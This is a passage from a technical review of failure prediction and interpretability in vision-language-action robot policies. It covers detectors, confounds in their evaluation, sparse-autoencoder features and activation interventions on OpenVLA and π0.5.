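A separate logistic regression for each time step predicted failure from either the raw activations or the features of a sparse autoencoder, averaged over the last 40 steps. Over all test frames, the AUROC was 0.80 with the raw activations and 0.81 with the sparse features, but these figures include late frames, which come almost entirely from failed attempts. A fairer test uses only the frames before the point of no return and compares them with frames from successful attempts at the same time steps. On this test, which covers only 25 failures, the AUROC was 0.65 with the raw activations and 0.71 with the sparse features (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79).

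The table shows how the detector with sparse features performs at three alarm thresholds. The last two columns show the results of applying its rates to 1,000 attempts, 100 of which fail.

| Threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning time | Useful alarms per 1,000 attempts | False alarms per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
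| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps | 88 | 576 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps | 55 | 225 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps | 33 | 126 |

At the low threshold, there are more than six false alarms for every useful one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes 450 false alarms but also 55 of the 88 useful ones, so there are still almost four false alarms for every useful one. The remaining useful alarms also leave much less time to react. The test set contained only 44 successful attempts, so the 14% is six attempts.

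### What an alarm is worth

Whether 33 useful alarms justify 126 false ones depends on how the robot responds. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) also restored simulator states, but they compared different responses from the same state. One of their policies, OpenVLA-OFT, is a variant of OpenVLA that outputs action chunks. It failed 66 times on altered LIBERO scenes. By a cautious estimate, 14 of these failures had a checkpoint from which simply continuing would succeed at least half the time. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also pause, back off and then continue. The point of no return therefore depends on the available responses as well as on the state of the scene.

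If the only response is to stop and start again, the alarm has to be very specific. Stopping a failing attempt early saves the time until it would have run out, while a false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt. For a detector that catches every failure, the two balance at a false-alarm rate of

p/(1 − p) × (saving per failure caught) / (cost per false alarm),

where p is the share of attempts that fail. If 10% fail and each failure caught saves a quarter of the cost of a false alarm, the break-even rate is 1/9 × 1/4 = 2.8%. With the costs that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed, even a detector that flagged every failure immediately could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. This applies to failures that only waste time. If a failure could break something or hurt someone, many more false alarms would be worth accepting.

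Imperfect warnings can also be useful when the response to them is less disruptive. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a system that moves the arm back along its recent path after an internal warning and then returns control to the policy. On LIBERO-10, it reduced the failure rates of three VLAs by 19% to 48%.

### Features linked to success and failure

Rogers and colleagues also looked for individual features that could describe a failure. For each of the autoencoder's 2,048 features, they took the 30 attempts in which it was most strongly active over a sustained period and counted the successes. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 attempts failed. This feature is strongly active when the robot is almost motionless next to the object it should pick up. In one task, for example, the gripper reaches a moka pot and stays in contact with it but never gets it onto the stove.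 For feature 1578, which is active while the arm carries an object to a basket, 28 of the 30 attempts succeeded.

Rogers and colleagues treat these features as markers of an outcome rather than its causes. "Stalled grasp" is more specific than "failure", but it doesn't explain why the grasp stalled. The meaning of feature 480 also varies between tasks: in another task, it activates when the gripper holds or touches a mug near an open microwave.

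To test the features' meanings more systematically, the researchers had a vision-language model describe each feature from video clips, then checked how well the description predicted the feature's activity in new clips. The descriptions' average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when descriptions of other features were used instead. But for feature 480 in the task with two moka pots, the figures were only 0.56 and 0.50.

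Some of the features linked to failure may mostly identify a task. For three of them, all of the top 30 attempts come from the task with two moka pots, which OpenVLA fails 88% of the time. Thirty random attempts at that task would include about 26 failures, so finding 29 in each feature's top 30 is not very surprising, especially since these features were picked as the most extreme of 2,048. The evidence for feature 480 is stronger because its top attempts come from four tasks.

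All of these features come from activations at layer 0, the start of OpenVLA's 32-layer language model, averaged over the image tokens. Activations this early probably encode the scene more than the policy's decision. An image of the gripper next to an unmoved pot late in an attempt already suggests trouble, so a classifier given only the camera image might predict failure equally well. Mahato and Ren note that their study lacks this comparison. Without it, the results don't show that the policy represents its coming failure, let alone that it acts on this information.

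### Elapsed time, the aftermath and the task

Failed attempts in LIBERO run longer than successful ones, so elapsed time alone can inflate a detector's score. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that in 500 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, the number of action chunks alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. Four detectors scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on whole attempts. On the first five chunks, which every attempt reaches, the same detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.63, and none was clearly better than chance. With only 14 failures, the study could have missed a weak early signal.

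A fixed early window removes the effect of elapsed time, but it can't be used to test later warnings. To test those, Li and colleagues compared only attempts still running at the same step, using a harder version of the tasks with 51 failures. One detector adds noise to the activations and measures how much the actions change. It was at chance for the first seven chunks and reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 after about twelve. By then, however, the remaining successes are mostly slow ones, which may resemble failures more than typical successes do.

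Even with the right comparison, a detector may respond to what happens after the mistake. In the simulated OpenVLA failures that Ahmed and colleagues studied, about 65% of the frames come after the failure onset. On their physical robot, where an operator stopped failing attempts early, only 9% to 14% of the frames come after it. Detectors based on named features had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks with the physical robot. The median AUROC on equally small samples of simulated attempts was between 0.86 and 1.00, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. The robot ran π0.5 instead of OpenVLA, which may account for some of the gap.

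The remedy is to score only the steps before the onset, or to count only alarms raised by then. This can considerably change how well a detector scores. Park and colleagues found that in three of four settings, the MLP version of *SAFE* raised its alarms after the onset on average. In one of those three, the average delay was 27% of the attempt's length.

Differences between tasks are harder to notice because they can raise the score from the first frame. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a software agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90, although it uses no information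 from the attempts themselves. Within either task, all its scores are equal, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The same calculation is possible for the 500 attempts that Rogers and colleagues recorded, because they give OpenVLA's success rate for each task. These rates range from 12% to 80%, and a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70, almost the same as the 0.71 they measured before the point of no return. A probe on image activations can easily identify the task from the objects in view, such as a moka pot or a book. The two figures cover different sets of attempts, so we can't subtract one from the other, but much of the early warning may come from recognizing which tasks are hard.

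Comparing successes and failures at the same task removes this effect. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors for software agents scored only 0.50 to 0.55 under this comparison. Testing a detector on unseen tasks is a weaker safeguard because, although it prevents the detector from memorising each task's success rate, hard tasks may still share a visible feature, such as an awkward object.

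### Detectors built for distribution shift

When researchers change the lighting or move the camera to provoke failures, a detector could score well by recognising the disturbance, without any information about how the attempt is going. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested OpenVLA on ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks with seven types of disturbance, for 1,400 attempts in all. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for changed object layouts to 77.5% for changed camera views, so recognising a moved camera would by itself help a detector predict failure.

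Their detector uses this clue explicitly. A classifier first predicts the type of disturbance from the initial image and instruction, with 91% accuracy. A logistic regression then combines the predicted type with 14 summaries of the actions so far, such as how much the movements change from one step to the next. It also uses the average of the policy's last-layer activations since step 10, compressed to 32 numbers. The researchers tested the detector on each task after training it on the other nine. The table shows the AUROC after 60 actions for different sets of inputs.

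| Inputs to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Type of disturbance only | 0.67 |
| Type and actions | 0.79 |
| Type and activations | 0.83 |
| Type, actions and activations | 0.85 |

All 1,400 attempts were still running at this point, so their length can't explain the result. The activations clearly add information beyond the type of disturbance, but that information takes time to build up. After 10 actions, the full detector scored only 0.69, little more than the type alone.

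A stricter test would compare successes and failures at the same task under the same disturbance. Zhu and colleagues did this for the actions. In 58 of the 70 combinations of task and disturbance, the median change from one movement to the next was larger in failed attempts than in successful ones. The same comparison for activations would show how much of their contribution is specific to the attempt. The detector was trained on all seven types of disturbance, so its scores measure performance on new tasks but not on unfamiliar disturbances.

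The false-alarm rate depends on when the detector can raise an alarm. If it makes a single decision after 60 actions, it catches 71% of the failures and flags 12.5% of the successes. If it instead raised an alarm as soon as the score crossed the threshold, it would catch 84% of the failures within those 60 actions, but it would also interrupt 51% of the successes.

The altered attempts that Rajaprakash and colleagues added to SAFE's data, with extra objects or reworded instructions, brought only modest gains in simulation. The F1 score, averaged over thresholds, rose from 0.71 to 0.75 for π0 and from 0.86 to 0.87 for OpenVLA. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.53 and 0.83, so the OpenVLA detector had little advantage over a constant alarm. (Their AUROC figures aren't comparable with those of other studies, because they compute them in a way that gives a constant alarm 0 instead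 of 0.5.)

The detector generally did worse when the added data also included changes in lighting, table texture and sentence structure than when it included only extra objects and reworded instructions. The researchers kept the amount of training the same, so the detector may have trained too little on each type of change.

On the real arm running π0, the detector remained worse than a constant alarm. Its F1 score was 0.58 when the altered attempts were added only to the training data, 0.45 when they were added only to the calibration data, and 0.54 when they were added to both. In a separate comparison on the real arm, a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real attempts scored 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on real attempts. The real training data had only 17 successes and 27 failures before the altered attempts were added, so having more examples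 may have mattered more than having realistic ones.

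## Sparse features that give a failure a name

To tell whether a policy failed because it had the wrong position for the bowl or because it closed the gripper too early, a researcher needs a list, in words, of what the policy was computing at the time. The raw numbers in an activation don't provide this list because very few of them have a single meaning. Sparse autoencoders convert these numbers into features that researchers can try to name.

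### Why one neuron mixes several quantities

A layer of OpenVLA outputs 4,096 numbers for each token, loosely called neurons here. The policy probably has to represent more than 4,096 facts about objects, words and movements. According to the usual account, a network represents each fact as a direction in activation space and fits in more directions than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition.

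For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and three quantities to represent. "Bowl grasped" has the direction (1, 0), "gripper closing" has (−0.5, 0.87) and "arm descending" has (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three quantities, so its value alone is ambiguous. But if only one quantity is present, the dot product of the activation with each direction is 1 for that quantity and −0.5 for the other two, so setting negative values to zero leaves only the quantity that is present.

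If "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing" are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The positive products identify the right two quantities, but at half their strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few quantities are present at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

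A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from recorded activations. It learns m directions u_i, each of length 1, where m is often several times the number of neurons. Its encoder computes a strength α_i for each direction, and its decoder adds the directions up again:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

α_i(x) = γ_i f_i(x)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i α_i(x) u_i.

Here x is the activation of one token and x̂ is its reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero, as in the example above. Training learns the matrix W_enc, the offsets b_enc and b_dec, the directions u_i and their scales γ_i by minimising

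L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i α_i(x).

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can use thousands of features for every token, and none of them has to have a clear meaning. If λ is too large, the autoencoder turns off features that are necessary for an accurate reconstruction. Ahmed and colleagues chose λ so that about 50 of the 16,384 features would be active per token. On LIBERO-Spatial, these active features left 19.5% of the variance in OpenVLA's activations unexplained. Other autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

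The training uses no labels, so a feature need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which is roughly how feature 480 came to be linked to stalled grasps. Even when the strongest examples look alike, the name may not fit the many weaker ones.

### Names that have to pass a test

MIND, the method that Ahmed and colleagues developed, names features by a fixed rule. They explain it with a toy policy that has only six features. At one moment, while the arm is still coming down towards a black bowl, the features have these strengths:

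| Feature | Name | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| 2 | gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| 3 | gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| 4 | bowl grasped | 0 |
| 5 | bowl lifted | 0 |
| 6 | arm going down next | 0.5 |

Feature 3 is active while feature 2 is not, which points to an early command to close.

A real policy has one such list, or code, for every token. MIND keeps these codes separate because the tokens have different roles. Features at the action tokens tend to reflect the upcoming movement, while those at an image patch can reflect the object in that patch.

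The possible names come from a list of concepts fixed in advance. Some describe the state of the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the policy's next action, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the researchers know at every frame which concepts are true. For each feature and concept, they compute two shares:

- precision, the share of the feature's activations during which the concept is true
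- recall, the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature is active.

Suppose feature 3 is active 200 times and the gripper is about to close in 190 of these cases. Its precision for "gripper closing next" is 95%. If the gripper is about to close 1,000 times in total, the feature's recall is 19%. A feature gets a concept's name only if it has at least 90% precision and 5% recall for that concept and is active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature takes the name of the one with the highest recall. The name must then meet the same thresholds on held-out attempts, and the feature must be active in at least five of those attempts, with no more than half of its activations in any one.

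In OpenVLA, between 15 and 31 features per LIBERO suite still matched an action label at unseen starting states, and between 13 and 28 still matched a state label. No individual neuron did, nor did any feature from an untrained copy of the policy. For π0.5 in simulation, the features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for individual neurons.

The thresholds affect what a diagnosis can find. A grasp feature with a recall of 5% is inactive 95% of the time its concept is true, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy has no signal for a grasp. Several features can share a name, which reduces this problem. But on a physical robot, linear probes found every concept in π0.5's activations, including concepts that had no named feature.

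The precision threshold creates a different problem because it rejects features that are often active when their concept is false. If the policy's estimate of the bowl's position is wrong, a feature that follows that estimate should be active when the gripper isn't near the bowl. The threshold is therefore more likely to keep features that follow the true state of the scene than features that follow the policy's mistaken estimate, so a wrong position may be harder to find than an early command.

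### An alarm that splits into named parts

For each named feature, MIND records whether it is active now, how much of the time it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. With z_t as the list of all these numbers at step t, the alarm score is

s_t = w·z_t + w_0.

The weights w come from a logistic regression that separates frames of successful attempts from frames after the failure begins in failed attempts. An alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

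Because the score is a weighted sum, its difference from the average score s̄ in successful attempts splits exactly into one term per number:

s_t − s̄ = Σ_j w_j (z_{t,j} − z̄_j).

If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and has been active in none of the recent frames instead of the usual 40%, it adds −3 × (0 − 0.4) = 1.2 to the score. If "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and has been active in 35% of recent frames instead of the usual 10%, it adds 0.5. Summing the terms for features with the same name gives that concept's contribution. A language model then turns the largest contributions, along with a record of when each concept was active, into a short note.

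In one OpenVLA attempt, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure onset. The command to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence and a forward movement 13%, while no feature for a grasped bowl had ever been active. The largest contribution, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but had stopped being active. Their absence shows that something was unusual but doesn't identify a specific fault.

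The ranking is fairly stable. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted the alarm 20 times on resampled data, the top concept stayed among the three largest in a median of 90% to 95% of the refits. But the split explains only the alarm's score, and a feature can raise that score by changing after a mistake it did not help cause.

### Clamping the named features

The researchers tested whether OpenVLA acts through the named features by clamping one at a time at 1.5 times its highest recorded value. They tested 14 movement concepts, such as "move up", on tasks not used to build MIND. For 12 of the concepts, the share of steps that moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features or random directions raised that share by no more than 8 percentage points. The other two concepts were both for moving down, and the share rose from about a third to 68% in one suite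 and 54% in another.

This is strong evidence that OpenVLA uses these features to move the arm. But the tests didn't include "gripper near the bowl", "bowl grasped" or the command to close, and the early-command explanation depends on all three.

On π0.5, clamping the feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while the share was 48% when random features were clamped. Clamping the named feature moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Ahmed and colleagues checked nine named features and four probes trained with labels, and all pointed against the direction that would increase the named action. Clamping a feature that pointed the other way moved the arm along +x in every step, but the success rate fell from 100% to 0%.

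They attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions. One possible reason is that its action expert refines a draft of the movement over several passes, and a feature that predicts +x may mostly reflect the current draft. If clamping makes the draft look too far along +x, the next pass may move it back. Whatever the reason, clamping a feature that predicts an action very well can still push the action the other way.

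### Good detection, poor diagnosis

The table compares how well MIND detects failures with how often its note gives the right type of failure. The full-activation detector uses the same labels and thresholds but no named features.

| Policy and tasks | AUROC, named features | AUROC, full activation | Failure type correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 19 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.89 | 0.91 | 9 of 14 |
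| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4 of 15 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 | 33% |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 | 3 of 8 |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 4 of 10 |

Named features detect failures about as well as the full activation. On π0.5 in simulation, their false-alarm rate was half that of the full activation, but with 88 successful attempts the difference is about two false alarms. The 0.991 score comes from a decision-tree model, not the weighted sum, so the exact split into contributions doesn't apply to that alarm.

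On the physical robot, the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.44 to 0.95 for the stove task and from 0.33 to 0.86 for the cups, so both include chance performance. Another version of the alarm reached 0.84 on the stove task, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.00. The researchers chose the candidate versions in advance but reported the best one for each task, so this figure is probably too high.

MIND is much worse at identifying the type of a failure than at detecting one. On LIBERO-Spatial, it separates failures from successes perfectly but gives the right type for only 2 of 19 failures. Across the three OpenVLA suites, it gives the right type for 15 of 48 failures. On the stove task, only 8 of the 11 failures had a type that could be established from the labels, and MIND was right for 3 of those 8.

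Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the record of active concepts lacks the ones needed to tell the failure types apart. The language model isn't the main problem, since a simple rule applied to the same record got only 16 of the 48 right, and 85% to 89% of the model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement agreed with the record. On the stove task, the most common confusion was between a lid that the robot never grasped and one that it grasped but didn't place. Features for holding the lid were briefly active in attempts where the hand never held it.

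Even a perfect score here would show only that MIND can identify which stage of the task went wrong. The simulator doesn't label whether the gripper closed short because of an early command or a wrong position, so these scores don't test the explanation that motivated the method.

### Starting from a known type of failure

Another approach is to define one type of failure first and then look for its features. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies "state hallucination", in which the policy continues as if it had achieved something it hasn't. For example, the gripper closes on empty air, moves to the plate and opens there.

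They sorted attempts into successes without such an episode, failures with one and other failures. For each feature, they recorded its highest activation in an attempt and averaged this over each group. They then computed

score = mean in hallucination failures − ½ (mean in successes + mean in other failures).

Subtracting the other failures keeps features that are active in every kind of failure from scoring highly. The selected features are weakly active in most successful attempts and become strongly active around when the robot acts as if it had achieved a state that it never achieved.

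Lee and colleagues then retrained OpenVLA and π0.5 to suppress these features and strengthen features linked to success. On average over simulated and real tasks, the hallucination rate fell by 21.7 percentage points and the success rate rose by 22.1. The policies still succeeded in 89% of the cases they had handled before, so the retraining also broke some working behaviour. The results go beyond correlation by showing that the features are useful targets for a repair. But because they combine the effects of both changes, they don't show that the suppressed features caused the original failures.

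### Features tied to moments in a task

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) chose features by when they change. They first reduced the path of the robot's hand to the fewest points whose connecting straight lines stay within a set distance of the real path. These points tend to fall at moments such as a grasp or a release. They then grouped points with similar camera images, robot states and times, and kept the groups that occurred in at least half of the attempts at a task.

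They then ranked features by how closely their activation around these moments matches a brief spike, a step up or a step down. The method finds the moments from the hand's path alone, so the choice of moments doesn't depend on the autoencoder. But if an object slips out of the gripper and the hand keeps moving as before, the method will miss it.

To test a feature, they multiplied its strength by a factor a and added only the resulting change to the activation:

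h′ = h + (a − 1) α_i u_i.

The part of the activation that the autoencoder can't reconstruct is unchanged. Setting a = 0 removes the feature. The table gives the average success rate in per cent after removing one feature at a time, for the top five features on OpenVLA and the top three on π0.5. Ranges cover four layers.

| Where the feature is | No change | Ranked by timing | Ranked by average activity | Random |
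|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language model | 96.7–96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 94.0–96.7 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4 | 0.0–15.2 | 0.0–0.2 | 73.0–95.7 |

On OpenVLA, when a feature activates predicts its importance much better than its average activity does. Removing a single feature from π0.5's vision-language model hardly affects the policy, but removing almost any highly ranked feature from the action expert makes the policy fail. Jin and colleagues interpret these failures as broad sensitivity. A strongly active feature also makes up more of the activation, so removing it disturbs the activation more.

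Even the features ranked by timing weren't specific to particular tasks. Removing them lowered success about equally on the tasks they had been selected for and on other tasks. Such a feature might show that a failure involves a grasp, but not what is wrong with the grasp.

Smaller changes had effects that were easier to interpret. Strengthening one action-expert feature by 50% made π0.5 lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and all 20 attempts succeeded. In another task, a feature from the random sample raised the lift by 6.1 cm with no failures in 30 attempts, so a useful feature could be found without the ranking.

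Jin and colleagues also replaced OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. At layer 24, the reconstructions captured 99.8% of the variance, but success fell from 68.0% to 0.2%. They explain that small errors can change which action token OpenVLA selects, after which the arm often stalls. The variance figure may also be misleading. Ahmed and colleagues excluded two OpenVLA tokens from their autoencoder because their vectors are far longer than the rest. If Jin and colleagues included such tokens, these could account for most of the variance and hide poor reconstructions of the other tokens. In either case, a list of active features can miss something the policy needs even when the reconstruction captures nearly all the variance.

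### Are most features memorised?

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorised features, which respond only to a particular scene, such as one kitchen or one arrangement of bowls, from general features, which respond to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many scenes and tasks. A policy that relies on a memorised feature may fail when the scene changes.

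The researchers fitted autoencoders to activations from the demonstrations used to fine-tune π0.5 and OpenVLA. At each timestep they averaged the activations of all tokens, about 768 of which come from images, into one vector. They did this because they consider a timestep the natural unit of robot behaviour, and because storing each token's activations separately for 2,000 attempts would take about 3.5 terabytes per layer.

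The researchers labelled 30 features per dataset by hand, half of them general and half memorised, and trained a classifier to label the rest. For LIBERO, the estimated probability that a feature is general is σ(v), where σ is the logistic function and

v = −4.20 + 1.89 o + 1.80 c + 0.52 a − 0.36 ℓ.

Here o is how often the feature switches on per attempt, counting only attempts in which it is active. The share of attempts in which it is ever active is c, its average peak strength is a, and ℓ is the typical length of an active period as a share of the attempt. The classifier gave these results, where DROID is a large and varied collection of real-robot demonstrations:

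| Policy and data | Active features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Some of the general features have clear effects. Strengthening a feature that is normally active just before a grasp made π0.5 hover above the object without picking it up. When a feature for carrying an object was strengthened, π0.5 skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. But many features that looked just as clear had weak or unpredictable effects.

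Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier misses some general features. One such feature is active at the start of attempts, when the arm is in its home position, and appears in 73% of attempts regardless of scene or task. With o = 1.00, c = 0.732, a = 0.037 and ℓ = 0.127, v is −1.02, which gives a 27% probability that the feature is general. If it appeared in every attempt, the probability would still be 37%. On LIBERO, a feature that switches on once per attempt is therefore almost certain to be classified as memorised, however many tasks it covers. Swann and colleagues recommend using the percentages of memorised features mainly to compare policies and datasets, and the drop from LIBERO to the more varied DROID is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

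Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low number of general features to the method. They argue that averaging over tokens mixes quantities that the policy represents separately, and that nobody tested the names assigned by hand on new attempts. Jin and colleagues also worked with separate tokens, citing Grant and colleagues' finding that doing so is essential for preserving a policy's actions.

But MIND's own results don't settle the matter. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of 16,384 features per suite (0.4%) kept a name at unseen starting states, about the same as the share of general features in the table above. The other features aren't necessarily memorised, since MIND can only assign names from its list. The result does show that some general features exist, as Swann and colleagues had already found. MIND's test of generality is also easier for π0.5 in simulation, where the held-out attempts are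 new arrangements of objects in the same task, so a feature specific to that task could pass.

Swann and colleagues also tried encoding tokens separately, but still averaged the image patches from each camera. They found fewer than ten general features per layer and thought more training data might help. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) used far more data, about 52 million token vectors from another VLA, MolmoAct2. It found that ordinary autoencoders divide a continuous quantity, such as the position of the robot's hand, among many features that each cover a small part of its range. A feature active only when the hand is in one corner of the table might appear in few attempts and look memorised, even if the policy represents position in a general way. The paper instead treats each small group of directions as a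 single feature.

The labelling method matters as well. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) applied the same four statistics and three new ones to π0.5, using new hand labels and activations from near the end of the network. It classified 64.1% of the visual features and 44.4% of the action features as memorised, compared with the earlier 97.4%. It also used one vector per timestep for each type of activation, so encoding every token separately isn't the only way to get a lower figure. The paper describes its labels as weak, and the two studies differ in so many ways that the gap has no single explanation.

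Settling the dispute would require varying token averaging and the labelling method separately. An experiment could record one policy on one set of attempts and fit two autoencoders of the same size to the same layer, one on averaged tokens and one on separate tokens. Both the statistical classifier and MIND's naming rule would then be applied to each autoencoder. If averaging is the cause, the memorised share should fall with separate tokens under either labelling method, whereas an effect of the labels should appear as a change between labelling methods under either autoencoder.

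Both sets of labels should also be tested in scenes that were not used for fitting or naming, because tasks within a LIBERO suite often share a scene. A general feature should keep its meaning in those new scenes. Counting features also gives a rarely active one the same weight as one that drives every grasp. The researchers should therefore remove the general and the memorised features in turn, with equally large disturbances, and measure how much the policy's success depends on each group.

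## Changing activations to find where a policy ignores information

Even if a probe can read a bowl's position from a policy's activations, the policy may not use that position to move. Suppose one number in an activation tracks where the bowl is in the image, and another depends on where the bowl usually is in that scene. In the demonstrations the bowl is always in its usual place, so both numbers correspond to the same position and the policy can learn to use either. If its later layers use only the second number and someone moves the bowl, the probe will still read the new position correctly, but the arm will reach for the usual one.

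The table lists four ways to change a policy's activations to detect whether it ignores information, where h is an activation and v is a unit vector.

| Intervention | What changes | What it shows if the behaviour changes as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | activations from another attempt replace the current ones at every step | the recorded activations are enough to produce the other behaviour |
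| Patching | one layer's activation comes from a run whose input differs in one respect | this difference can reach the movement through that layer |
| Adding a direction | h becomes h + αv | later layers respond to this direction |
| Removing a direction | h becomes h − (h·v)v | later layers need this direction |

Unchanged behaviour is harder to interpret. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant and colleagues found 20 of the 1,024 numbers in the last layer of π0.5's action expert that help to tell tasks apart. When they replaced these 20 with the values from a different task, the policy still completed its original task every time for three of the five task pairs. Replacing 15 numbers linked to the direction of movement had equally little effect, even though the arm must get its direction from somewhere. So although the policy seems to ignore the 20 task numbers, the other thousand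 or so numbers probably contain the same information.

### One patching experiment from start to finish

Grant and colleagues also used patching to find out where π0.5 gets its goal. They tested it on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, which the policy can't tell apart from the image alone. With the true instruction, the policy succeeded in 139 of 150 attempts. It succeeded in 12 when they replaced the instruction with function words that filled the same number of tokens, so that every other token stayed in its place.

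Next, they ran three rollouts with the true instruction, recorded the activations at the instruction's tokens in an early layer of the vision-language model, and averaged them. They then ran the policy with the filler again, replacing the activations at the filler's tokens in that layer with the averaged ones. The rest of the network ran as usual. The policy now succeeded in 137 of 150 attempts, so the patch closed (137 − 12)/(139 − 12) = 98% of the gap.

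The patch changes thousands of numbers, so they also tried a much smaller edit. They took the difference between the activations with the true instruction and with the filler, averaged it over the token positions, and added this single direction to every instruction token. At layer 2 this gave 113 successes, closing 80% of the gap. A random direction of the same size gave 6 successes, and the edit for a different task gave 2.

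The controls show that the content of the edit matters, not just its size. Once the goal is present in this layer, the later layers can carry it out. Similarly, if a robot fails despite a correct instruction, but patching in an early layer's activations from a successful attempt makes it succeed, the fault probably lies at or before that layer.

In a pilot, edits at layers 9 and 13 failed, but the policy may still have had the instruction at those layers, carried by other tokens. The experiment also only supplies a missing goal, and doesn't test whether an edit could override a competing instruction. Similar edits worked on three other VLAs but not on OpenVLA-OFT. It succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts with the edit, compared with 6 with the filler and all 30 with the true instruction.

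### How much behaviour depends on the instruction

A linear probe on the late layers of each of these five VLAs can distinguish different kinds of prompt with over 99% accuracy. An earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reported a similar figure, claimed that an empty prompt leaves success unchanged, and concluded from both that the policies read the instruction without using it. The newest version has far more data, and its results are more mixed. The table shows success rates in per cent with the correct instruction and with an empty one. X-VLA and SmolVLA are smaller VLAs, with about 0.9 and 0.45 billion parameters.

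| Policy | Object | Spatial | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 → 31.6 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 92.6 → 5.8 | 86.4 → 56.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 → 96 | 92 → 58 | 98 → 12 | – |
| X-VLA | 100 → 60 | 98 → 48 | 94 → 10 | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93 → 70 | – | 97 → 0 | 83 → 67 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 → 0 | – | – | – |

OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite is the only case where a policy hardly depends on the instruction. On Goal, every policy tested falls to 12% success or less, which is close to chance. Grant and colleagues conclude that policies use the instruction when the scene alone doesn't determine the goal. SmolVLA doesn't fit this well, since without an instruction it fails completely on a suite where other policies can often succeed.

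The policies take fairly crude information from the instruction. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Changing the object's name in the same scene had no statistically significant effect on where the robot's hand ended up. The 99% figure is compatible with these results, because distinguishing an empty prompt from a full one, or a negated prompt from a plain one, doesn't require understanding what the robot should do.

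In another experiment, the researchers gave π0.5 an empty prompt and injected the activations that its vision-language model had produced with the correct prompt. The success rate rose from 6% to 80% on Goal, from 22% to 70% on Object and from 62% to 78% on Spatial, although the last difference isn't statistically significant. This shows that the injected activations are enough to produce the right actions, but they probably contain the instruction as well as the image, because the image and instruction tokens in this model attend to each other. The result therefore doesn't show that the image alone is enough, although the researchers interpret it as evidence that visual context dominates.

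With the same kind of injection, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 14% to 15% of attempts. On the Object suite, this policy succeeds in 96% of attempts with an empty prompt and no injection, so the injection itself must have broken the behaviour.

### Where the instruction stops affecting the movement

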